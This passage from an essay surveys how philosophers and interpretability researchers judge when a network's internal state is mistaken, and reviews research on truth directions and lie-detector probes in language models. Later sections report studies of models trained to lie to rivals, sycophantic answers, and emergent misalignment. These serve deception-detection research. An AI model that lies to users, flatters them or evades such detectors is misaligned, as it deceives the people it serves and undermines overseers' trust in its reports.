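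A frog's visual system sends a signal when it detects a small, dark, moving object, and the frog shoots out its tongue. Snapping at such objects fed the frog's ancestors only when the objects were food. On Millikan's account, the signal therefore means that food is there, and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has misrepresented it. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, describes monkeys that run up trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The first call is true if running up a tree is what the monkeys should do to survive, as it is when a leopard is near.

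Critics object that this can make contents too specific. Infected flies did not help the frog's ancestors survive, so perhaps the signal means "food that is not infected". Millikan replies that the visual system can't have the function of registering infection, because nothing that reaches the frog's eyes carries information about it.

Donald Davidson's "Swampman" is a harder case. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact duplicate of a living person. The duplicate has no history of selection, so on the classical version of the theory its states mean nothing, even though they work exactly as the person's do. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's reply that Swampman's states would mean nothing at first but would acquire content as it learned from its successes and failures. If learning can create functions as evolution does, a trained network's states can have them too. But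 Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that such theories explain what a state represents only in a system already organised to represent things. If so, they can't show that a language model is such a system.

### One meaning and some mistakes

In the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, Wentworth and Petersen apply this debate to interpretability. If a network sometimes mistakes other animals for horses, its real horse direction will be active on, for example, cows at night, and may be inactive on some horses. It will therefore fail a test researchers often use, which is whether activations along a direction are high if and only if horses are involved.

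A researcher who lists the inputs that activate such a direction may conclude that it is polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. Wentworth and Petersen point out that it may instead have a single meaning and activate in error on some inputs. The list is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. They therefore suggest asking what training optimised the direction for, as well as what it does now. Wentworth argues that Millikan's account at least addresses error, which methods based only on correlation do not, though he does not endorse it as the final answer.

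Consider a network that restores grainy pictures and has an internal state, H, that is active for horses and for cows at night. When H is active, later layers fill in a horse's coat. During training, this reduced the loss on pictures of horses and increased it on pictures of cows. H persisted through training because it helped restore horses, and its activations for cows at night are errors that training did not remove. But if later layers used H only to fill in four legs, it would have helped with both animals, and "horse or cow at night" or something broader would be a better description. One could test for this difference by suppressing H on pictures of cows at night and measuring whether the restoration improves.

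One reader of the dialogue asked how a response to cows at night could be a malfunction if no such cow had appeared during selection, since nothing would have selected against the response. On Millikan's account it still could be, because the test is what explained past successes. Filling in a horse's coat worked because the pictures showed horses, and this is true whether or not other pictures showed cows at night. The reader proposed looking at future selection instead, so that H is malfunctioning if later feedback would remove the response. That would make a state's current meaning depend on events that may never happen.

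Another reader doubted that training shapes individual components at all. A network could recognise objects perfectly even if each component responded to an odd mixture, such as horses, cows at night, submarines and the back legs of tarantulas, as long as the components together distinguished all the objects. Training would then not have optimised any one of them to mean "horse". This limits Wentworth and Petersen's suggestion, because knowing that a network misclassifies cows does not tell us that any single direction inside it has a function.

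The researcher's tools can also cause apparent errors. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. If its "cat" feature is active for raccoons, the model may be confusing the two animals, or the autoencoder may have failed to separate animals that the model distinguishes. A researcher has to check that the error comes from the model before calling its internal state mistaken.

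### Bad predictions as the standard of error

One reader proposed a different standard, on which activating a horse neuron for a cow at night is a mistake if and only if it leads to bad predictions. If the observer expects a flashlight to reveal a horse and sees a cow instead, the observer was objectively wrong, whatever evolution or training did. If the observer had expected brown fur and black-and-white spots with equal probability, the neuron might accurately be described as meaning "horse or cow at night".

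The table applies both standards to the network that restores pictures.

| What happens when H is active | By function | By prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The picture shows a cow at night, and later layers fill in a horse's coat | mistaken, if H survived training because it helped to restore horses | mistaken |
| The picture shows a cow at night, and later layers fill in a blend of the two animals, as training rewarded them for doing | not mistaken | not mistaken |
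| The picture shows a cow at night, but later layers detect the horns and fill in a cow's coat | mistaken, if H's function is to indicate horses | not mistaken |
| The picture shows a horse, but a fault in later layers gives it stripes | not mistaken | mistaken |

The two standards agree on the ordinary case. They disagree when later layers repair an error or introduce one, and in those cases the functional standard seems better at locating the fault. In the striped horse example, the bad prediction shows only that something went wrong between input and output. H was correct, and someone repairing the network would need to know that the error arose after it.

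A researcher can apply the prediction standard without knowing how the network came about. Its supporter also wanted it to cover distinctions that never mattered to anyone's survival, such as telling stars from comets. But it can't fully explain error, because a prediction of brown fur is itself about something, and we still need to know what would make that prediction wrong. In the picture network, this regress ends at the output, which we can compare with the original picture because the network's task was to restore it. The prediction standard therefore also depends on knowing what the network is supposed to do.

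### Testing for error by correcting it

Harding's misrepresentation criterion, that a state must be able to be wrong, is meant to explain failures, just as the criterion of use helps to explain successes. A state that carries no information about a property does not represent that property, so it cannot misrepresent it. To misrepresent a property, a state must belong to a set of activations that carry information about it, and later layers must use the state as a sign of something untrue of this input.

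Harding makes this testable with an edit to the activation. Let q be the answer the researcher wants later layers to read, given as probabilities over the possible labels. An edit a satisfies the *modify* condition if, for every successful probe g that might plausibly resemble those layers,

KL(q ‖ g(a(h))) < KL(q ‖ g(h))

The edit must move every such probe's reading closer to q. A *modify* intervention must also leave readings of other properties nearly unchanged. If q is the true answer for the input, Harding calls the edit a *correct* intervention. The activation misrepresents the property if and only if this correction improves the model's output in an expected way.

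In Harding's "waltzes" example, a model may have rejected a grammatical sentence because it misclassified the noun "waltzes" as a verb. The correct answer gives "noun" a probability of 1. Suppose a probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.1 on the original activation and 0.8 after the edit. The divergence from the correct answer then falls from 3.3 bits to 0.3 bits. If the other plausible probes also move closer to "noun" and readings of other properties hardly change, the edit is a correction. The explanation then predicts that the model will give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. If that probability doesn't rise, the misclassification did not cause the error, or at least not at the place tested.

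An edit might also make the model more likely to call any sentence grammatical. One could check this on sentences that are ungrammatical for unrelated reasons, where correcting a part of speech should make no difference. Another check uses the more general *modify* intervention. Changing a noun's reading to "verb" in a sentence that the model judges correctly should produce the same kind of error as with "waltzes".

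The test can also help with the disjunction problem. If H means "horse", its activity on a picture of a cow at night is false, and correcting it should improve the restored picture, whereas if H means "horse or cow at night", there is nothing to correct. An improvement after turning H down would favour "horse". But what counts as an improvement depends on the task, and Harding stipulates the task instead of deriving it from the model's history. If someone wanted to use the network to find large animals at night, the same edit would make it perform worse.

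### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Yetman gives four conditions, none of which refers to error, that together suffice for a state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances.

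Yetman argues that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain success and failure. Someone who aligns a map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost every time, even if the map is accurate. Conversely, errors need not cause failure, as with the map that is accurate only for highways. Yetman also observes that knowledge is a representational state and can't be false.

These are good objections to Harding's test. If the later layers use a state badly, correcting the state may not improve the output, and if the task never depends on the mistaken part, the test won't detect it. But we can call the Toronto map inaccurate only because there is a fact about which streets it depicts. As for knowledge, what a person knows is true, but the person could have been in the same kind of state about something false.

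Without a condition on error, Yetman's account also seems unable to decide what H represents. H carries information about horses, and the network exploits it in robust behaviour related to horses, but the same is true of "horse or cow at night". The condition on mechanisms is meant to exclude irrelevant contents, such as the ink a map carries information about. It doesn't exclude this one, because the same mechanism handles both animals in the same way. This may not matter for Yetman's purposes, since Yetman remains neutral about whether language models represent the world or only text, but anyone who wants to say that a state is false needs more than the account provides.

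### Predicting text and describing the world

For a language model, the "horse or cow at night" question becomes whether a state stands for a fact or for what people write about it, which Petersen raises in the dialogue with Wentworth. A model that writes "Santa exists" may be performing well if its task is to predict the next token, even though it may seem to be wrong.

In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese dictionary, which defines unknown symbols with more unknown symbols. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) restate Harnad's problem for networks that compute with vectors. They separate five ideas that people call "grounding" and consider referential grounding, the connection between a state and the thing it is about, essential to this problem. The other four concern links to perception and movement, relations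 among representations, communication, and knowledge.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models trained only on text can be grounded in this sense, particularly after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores then guide further training. They hold that this training history can connect a model's states to the world in the way that meaning requires, and that adding images or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

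*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) uses an example to show that whether a model's answer is wrong depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard the news and most still write that the capital is Warsaw. A model that has not been retrained also answers "Warsaw", which is wrong if its task is to name the capital but right if its task is to predict the most likely next word.

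To decide between these tasks, Williams uses Shea's idea that success is whatever helped reinforce a behaviour in the past. In pretraining, the feedback depends on how well the model predicts the next token. True sentences are often likely, but they affect the model's weights only through their likelihood. RLHF gives different feedback, so it supports a different description of the task, but this helps only if the raters' preferences depend on the facts. Raters reward a model for getting the geography right if they check its answers against an atlas, but for matching common belief if they choose what sounds right.

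Similar structure in a model and in the world doesn't settle the question either. Researchers have found that words for similar colours produce similar activations in language models. Williams points out that people also use those words in similar contexts, so the model may be relying only on patterns in text that happen to match the similarities between the colours. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests how patterns in text might be connected to the things the words refer to. When people use words to refer to things, they create relations among the words, and training can turn those relations into stable numerical ones.

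A definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, keeps the world and the data apart. The world W produces data X through some process of observation α. A network computes internal activations Z from X by a function f₁. These contain a world model M if there are simple functions φ, from the world to M, and g, from the activations to M, such that

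φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

for each state w of the world, at least approximately. Reading M from the activations then gives the same result as looking at the world directly.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate this with a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether a review was positive or negative. W includes the reviewers and their feelings, X is the text, and M is the reviewer's sentiment. Changing the neuron's value could make the network write positive or negative text, so its representation of M also had a causal effect. To exclude trivial cases, they call a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function could read it directly from the data, and "emergent" only if no such function could read it from the output.

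Distinguishing W from X allows an internal state to be false. If an unhappy customer writes a sarcastic review that seems full of praise, the neuron's activation may match the wording but not the customer's mood. But the definition doesn't determine which of these the neuron represents. A researcher could choose φ to be the customer's mood or the tone of the text, and both would fit most reviews. The choice has to be based on what training rewarded and how the rest of the network uses the neuron.

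### What would justify calling a state false

In the imaginary model from the first section, the verdict direction tags "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as true. Evidence about training would have to show what made that tag useful. The most informative cases are those where the facts and the usual wording disagree, as with popular misconceptions. If training rewarded the model for following the facts in such cases, and the tag came to do the same, it would be reasonable to judge the tag by the facts. If training rewarded following the wording, the tag could be wrong about what people write, but there would be little reason to call it wrong about the world. Researchers with copies of a model from different stages of training could compare how the tag changes on sentences where the facts and the usual wording agree and on sentences where they disagree.

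The researcher would have to show that later layers use the tag as information about where Bissau is. If they do, correcting the tag should change more than the answer to one question. For example, the model might now say that the city's official language is Portuguese instead of French, while its answers about Paris stay the same. The researcher would also have to confirm that the error is not an artefact of the probe and that no later layer corrects it. If a later layer does correct it, the tag may be false even though the model's answer is right.

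Wu sets a stricter requirement, that an error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only in an observer's judgement. A rise in the loss during training may qualify, because it changes the weights. Once training ends, a wrong answer need not change them. A developer who wants to repair the model can still judge its states by what training shaped them to do, without first showing that the model registers its own mistakes.

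The Bissau tag is wrong whether we judge it against text or against the world, because people who write about the city also place it in Guinea-Bissau. In the Kraków case, the two standards give different results. If a model was trained only to predict text, its training history supports using the text standard, under which "Warsaw" is still correct.

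## Tracking truth: the search for an internal mark of true and false

Since 2022, many researchers have searched language models for a truth direction, a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. They have found directions that do this well for sentences about cities, numbers and translations. Success on these sentences does not show that a direction meets the last of the five conditions, that it tracks truth rather than something that usually accompanies it.

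### Four things that usually agree

A direction that separates "The city of Paris is in France" from "The city of Paris is in Australia" could track what is true, what the model treats as true, what people commonly say, or what the user expects to read. The table shows how these could differ in the imaginary model from the first section.

| Sentence and situation | It is true | The model treats it as true | People commonly say it | The user expects it |
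|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France", in answer to an ordinary question | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "The city of Bissau is in Congo", in answer to an ordinary question | no | yes | no | no |
| "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", in answer to a user who wants the facts | no | no | yes | no |
| "The city of Paris is in Australia", after the user asks the model to play a liar | no | no | no | yes |

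Most training sets for probes contain only sentences like the one in the top row and obviously false counterparts, so a probe can learn to follow any of the four. Researchers can't easily avoid this, because the facts they can label are settled ones. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that, on such facts, the true statements are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe.

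### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose judging candidates by accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of these criteria to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy is the requirement from the first section that the readings be mostly right about facts the model should have learned.

Coherence means that the readings fit together. If the reading for "Paris is in France" is high, the one for "Paris is not in France" should be low. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading. The method should also work on sentences that join simpler ones with "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but coherent readings should not classify both "even" and "odd" as true.

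Uniformity requires one way of decoding to work for every subject. A model would not meet this requirement if true sentences about cities lay at one end of a direction and true sentences about numbers lay at the other, because each subject would need its own decoding. Herrmann and Levinstein adopt this standard for practical reasons. A model could track truth separately for each subject, but researchers could not then read its beliefs on subjects they had not studied.

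Use requires the model to draw on the state when working out what to write, as one draws on a belief. This is harder to test for truth than for grammar. If a researcher changes the stored grammatical number of "People" from plural to singular, the model should prefer "is" to "are" as the next word. Changing a belief allows no such simple prediction, because the belief's effect depends on what the model is trying to do. For example, accurate beliefs help a model whether it is informing people or deceiving them.

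### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a truth direction from coherence alone, without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), begins with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" The researcher writes out each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No" and saves the activations for both versions. Subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and doing the same for "No", removes most of the difference due to the words themselves. A linear probe then converts each pair of activations into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" version and the "No" version are true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

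L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 when p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, and 0.25 when both are 0.5.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any general preference for one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This did not affect most models, but UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that CCS could recover what a model treats as true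 even when the model outputs something else.

The argument for CCS was that few features other than truth would satisfy the loss. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies it perfectly. Let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if not. If a probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also 0 because one of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the probe reaches the lowest possible loss using only the number of letters.

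Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem. It shows that any probe can be made to follow any property exactly by replacing its output p with 1 − p for both versions of each question on which the probe's answer differs from the property. This leaves the loss unchanged, provided the loss is first corrected to penalise "both true" and "both false" equally.

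The theorems do not show that a linear probe could compute the letter count from real activations, or that training would find such a probe. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, prompts containing film reviews, with "Banana" added to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. CCS and two other methods that use no labels did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

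In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added randomly assigned opinions to the reviews, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompt only described Alice's general attitude, nearly half the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the texts where that attitude was relevant. A model trained to follow instructions showed the effect clearly only after the prompt repeated the opinion several times. In all these cases, CCS seems to have found whatever feature was most prominent in the activations.

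This is an example of the non-identifiability discussed earlier, and more questions of the same kind would not help. The 71.2% accuracy still shows that something related to the right answers is often prominent. But coherence does not explain why CCS finds it, and CCS can't distinguish the model's own view from the view of a character in the prompt.

### Sentences with "not"

Probes trained on labels had a different problem, which was that their readings of sentences and their negations were not coherent. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported high accuracy for probes trained on sentences such as "Penguins can fly", but their datasets contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve this.

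Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failure in 2024 by arguing that truth occupies two dimensions. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, defines these using average activations. For plain sentences, t_A is the average activation of true sentences minus that of false ones, and t_N is the same difference for negated sentences. Up to scaling, the general truth direction is t_G = (t_A + t_N)/2 and the polarity direction is t_P = (t_A − t_N)/2. True sentences lie further along t_G than false ones, whether plain or negated. True plain sentences also lie further along t_P than false ones, but the order is reversed for negated sentences.

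A probe trained on plain sentences finds something close to t_A, which is t_G + t_P. How it ranks negated sentences depends on

t_A · t_N = (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, this is negative, and the probe tends to rank negated sentences backwards. Vicidomini measured this effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. A direction fitted to plain sentences had an AUROC of 0.981 on other plain sentences but only 0.079 on negated ones. On the same negated sentences, t_G had an AUROC of 0.954.

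The method also works on larger models. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a general direction in Qwen3-32B to sentences about cities and translations, along with their negations. Its AUROC was 1.0 on plain and negated sentences. On new statements, the general direction scored between 0.94 and 1.00 in each of the 15 models studied. In the median model, though, it caught only half of the statements it should have flagged when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of statements.

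Backward rankings can also occur without the word "not". Marks and Tegmark, who made the dataset of city sentences, trained probes on "larger than" sentences about numbers and tested them on "smaller than" sentences. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their published scores with those of a classifier that uses only the wording. That classifier scored 0.00 on the "smaller than" sentences, where guessing would score 0.5. It had presumably learned that sentences beginning with a large number tend to be true, but the reverse holds for "smaller than" sentences. The probe on a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, little better than the wording classifier, and the probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55.

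After training on both kinds of number sentence, probes on both models scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, while the wording classifier scored 0.49. This is good evidence that the probes detect something in the models beyond the wording of the sentences.

### How the direction changes through the layers

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes for plain sentences about cities were almost perfect from layer 4 on. But in layers 4 to 10, these probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", which means they ranked nearly every true one below the false ones. In the middle layers, the probes began to rank negated sentences correctly.

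The lengths of t_P and t_G explain the change. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers t_G was the larger. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional account describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

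In the early layers, the probes behaved like a probe that follows the imaginary model's pairing direction. Such a probe registers only how well the names go together, so it is right about plain sentences and wrong about negated ones. It correctly labels "The city of Paris is in Australia" as false, because "Paris" and "Australia" seldom occur together, but for the same reason it also labels "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. A researcher who tested only plain sentences would have had no reason to prefer layer 20 to layer 6.

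Poulis and colleagues also tested harder sentences. At layer 25, probes trained on plain sentences still worked on negated ones and on pairs joined by "and". They also worked on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a model can judge by checking each city. With five cities, the model has to count. A probe trained on five-city sentences scored 0.82 on them, while a probe trained on two-city sentences scored only 0.57. Layer 25 also separated true from false sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", but the separation weakened with two operations, and probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

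This counts against uniformity, but it could have more than one explanation. The model may not have computed the answer, or it may have stored it elsewhere or in a form that a linear probe can't read. Comparing the probes' outputs with the model's answers could help distinguish these explanations, but Poulis and colleagues did not analyse those answers.

Asking the model to judge a sentence also changed the directions. When the prompt began with "Is the following correct?", probes for simple facts found directions almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Differently worded questions produced similar directions. Adding the question also helped some probes transfer. Probes trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred weakly to simple facts without the question but scored 0.96 with it.

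Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, found a related effect when models judged their own answers. A direction that separated correct from incorrect answers had an AUROC of 0.741 at the end of the answer and 0.812 after the prompt asked whether the answer was correct. The increase occurred in all 14 combinations of model and dataset. Some of the computation behind a model's judgment of a sentence may therefore occur only when the prompt asks for that judgment, so a probe on a sentence without such a question may detect something else.

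### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested uniformity across subjects instead of levels of difficulty. They collected statements whose truth is a matter of definition, empirical fact, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") or ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of these five kinds generalised well to the others.

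The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two datasets of lies. For the first, which contained sycophantic answers, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a note from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the expert's answer and as honest when it kept its own. For the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user therefore expected false statements, so Ying and colleagues counted the true ones as lies.

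The 0.55 means something different in each case. The second dataset's labels are reversed, so the probes would have scored 0 if they had followed literal truth and 1 if they had followed what the user expects. A score near chance means that they followed neither consistently. In the sycophancy test, the probes may have missed that the model was stating a view it no longer held or never held. But the model may instead have changed its view, as a person might on hearing from an expert, in which case there was no lie to detect.

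A single probe trained on all the datasets together scored well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that probes trained on a single domain fail to find it. They also removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes worked on their own domain but were close to chance on others. Ying and colleagues therefore propose that models contain truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work in all domains to ones that work in only one.

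The angles between the probes' directions predicted the failures. Most dimensions of the activations barely vary, so Ying and colleagues weighted each dimension by how much the data vary along it. The weighted angle explained 98% of the variation in how well one probe did on another's dataset, while the ordinary angle explained 56%. By both measures, sycophantic lies were closer to other falsehoods before the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on facts, logic, fiction and definitions scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 in the chat version.

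The high scores from joint training are weaker evidence about truth than they appear. The test sentences were new but came from the same datasets as the training sentences, so the result does not show that the probe would work on a new kind of lie, and Ying and colleagues warn that it might not. A direction that scores well on both ordinary facts and the "dishonest person" dataset can't be tracking literal truth, because the labels are reversed in one of them. It may track whether a statement is appropriate to the situation.

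### What is true and what the prompt asks for

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can come to follow what the prompt asks for. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this way until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained on conversations with allies then scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which could easily be read as a sign that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

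But a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so data from allies alone can't determine which one a probe learns. With rivals, they are always opposite, so a probe that scores 0.006 for the truth scores 0.994 for the required answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the secret value, so the probe may only have decoded a retained copy of the input. The experiment shows that the truth was still decodable, but not that the model believed or used it. It also does not show that probes trained on allies always fail. In the models Jayabahu studied layer by layer, such probes could score 1.000 in earlier layers even when their rankings were reversed in later ones.

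*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* separates truth from three properties that usually accompany it. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more probable. In the persona test, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. In the compliance test, the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank the correct but wrongly formatted "(13)" above "[11]". The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B.

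| Training data for the probe | Likelihood | Persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated statements about cities and translations | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as replies from an assistant | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Replies as above, with chemical symbols added, and questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probes in the first two rows were trained on data that included negated sentences, as Bürger and colleagues recommended, and do not seem to follow likelihood. But they nearly always ranked the false answer in the right format above the true one in the wrong format. The third probe's perfect scores are partly due to its training data, which separated truth from likelihood and compliance. Better evidence for this probe comes from a test in which factual and false answers followed instructions to play a conspiracy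 theorist or another character with false beliefs. It separated the factual answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.607 and 0.885 for the other two probes.

Other properties probably correlate with truth in the same way. On another model, an older lie detector scored almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.171 on the role-play answers.

### Claims that people used to believe

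A false answer can be likely within one conversation without being a common belief. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) come closer to testing common belief in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, which uses claims that educated people once accepted. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, and collected false statements each character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They used truth probes to score statements on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

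Fine-tuning the model on 300 in-character answers made it identify as the character 98.4% of the time, but raised the probe's score for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that are true today and that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that such role-play mostly changes what a model writes rather than what it represents as true.

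Judging by the figures, these false beliefs also scored about 0.38 before the training, well above the average for false statements. The probe may partly track how often texts assert a claim, or the model may be less certain about old theories than about obvious falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

They also tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. In the Llama version, probe scores for false claims denying or praising historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model's behaviour changed too. Across a wider range of false claims, it stood by the claim 56% of the time when challenged and reasoned from it in 82% of follow-up questions. The role-playing models stood by their characters' beliefs 14.2% of the time and reasoned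 from them 34.5% of the time.

This would fit a direction that plays the role of belief, but the results of a more thorough form of character training fit less well. That training raised the probe's score by only 0.124, yet the models defended their characters' claims 62.3% of the time. Either the probe misses part of what supports this behaviour, or the models learned to defend claims they do not treat as true.

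### Steering and the standard of use

To test use directly, Ying and colleagues took the directions they had found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and added them to the model's activations at layer 15. They gave it 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer a⁺ and a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured the change in

log P(a⁺ | question) − log P(a⁻ | question)

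Steering along domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduces the odds by about 7%. The sycophancy-specific direction lowered it even more.

On this evidence, no direction meets both the uniformity and use criteria. The general direction gives good readings in every domain tested, but steering along it does not make the model more truthful. Steering along the specific directions has some of the intended effect, but these directions do not work across domains. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a mixture of specific ones, which a probe can read but the model does not use as a unit. Their hypothesis does not depend on whether the model uses the direction, because they define truth directions by what a probe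 can decode. By Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, a direction the model does not use is not yet belief-like, however well it works as a detector.

The experiment does not rule out that the model uses a general direction. The effects were small, the test covered one model and only factual questions, and the general direction also reflects sycophancy. Even if the direction does mark sentences as true, adding it throughout would mark both the correct and the wrong answer as true, so it is unclear how the model's choice between them should change. Marks and Tegmark used a more specific test, changing the reading for a single sentence to see whether the model's answer switched between "True" and "False".

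Jang and colleagues added their direction for correct answers at an intermediate layer while a model judged whether an answer was correct. Each unit added raised the log-odds of the reply that meant "correct" by 2.39 when the choices were "Yes" and "No", which multiplies the odds by about 11. The increase was 1.30 when "A" meant correct and 0.46 when "B" did. Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels had almost no effect. Since the direction favored whichever letter meant "correct", it does more than promote a particular word.

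Their main experiment concerned what happens when the instructions change. A direction fitted to the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" scored 0.815. When the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the same direction fell to 0.650, although the answers under judgement had not changed. To find the cause, Jang and colleagues gave the models the same input under two instructions and subtracted one activation from the other. Over many inputs, the differences lay mostly in a few directions, typically eight. If E contains these directions and w is the original one, then

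w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w

is the part of w that does not depend on how the model has to express its judgement. On the negated question, w′ scored 0.802, almost as well as a probe trained on that question.

When models judged whether a response was safe, negating the question lowered the original direction's score to 0.480, while w′ scored 0.891. When negation led a model to give contradictory verdicts on the same input, w′ matched the model's verdict on the ordinary question.

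This is the best evidence so far for a state that stays the same while the model's words change, but two of the standards still need more evidence. The steering result is for w, which also carries information about how to answer, so it does not show that the model uses w′ alone. The prompt also asks for these judgements, and they may differ from what the model computes when it reads or writes a sentence without being asked to judge it.

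### When the model itself is mistaken

Nearly all these experiments use facts that the models get right, so what the models treat as true matches what is true. Two studies from November 2026 look at cases the models get wrong.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If a probe classifies both as true, it must be wrong about one of them, and a researcher can see this without knowing which statement is true. But probes trained on both statements of each pair often classified the false one as true and the true one as false. These answers are consistent with each other, so no consistency test can detect the error.

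Probes on different models also tended to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.28. If two probes each accept 20% of false statements, both would accept the same statement in 4% of cases if their errors were independent, and in about 8.5% with this correlation. Models that learned from similar texts may share false beliefs, which the probes detect accurately. The probes themselves may also be wrong because they learned the same shortcut from the same labels. The correlation does not distinguish between these explanations.

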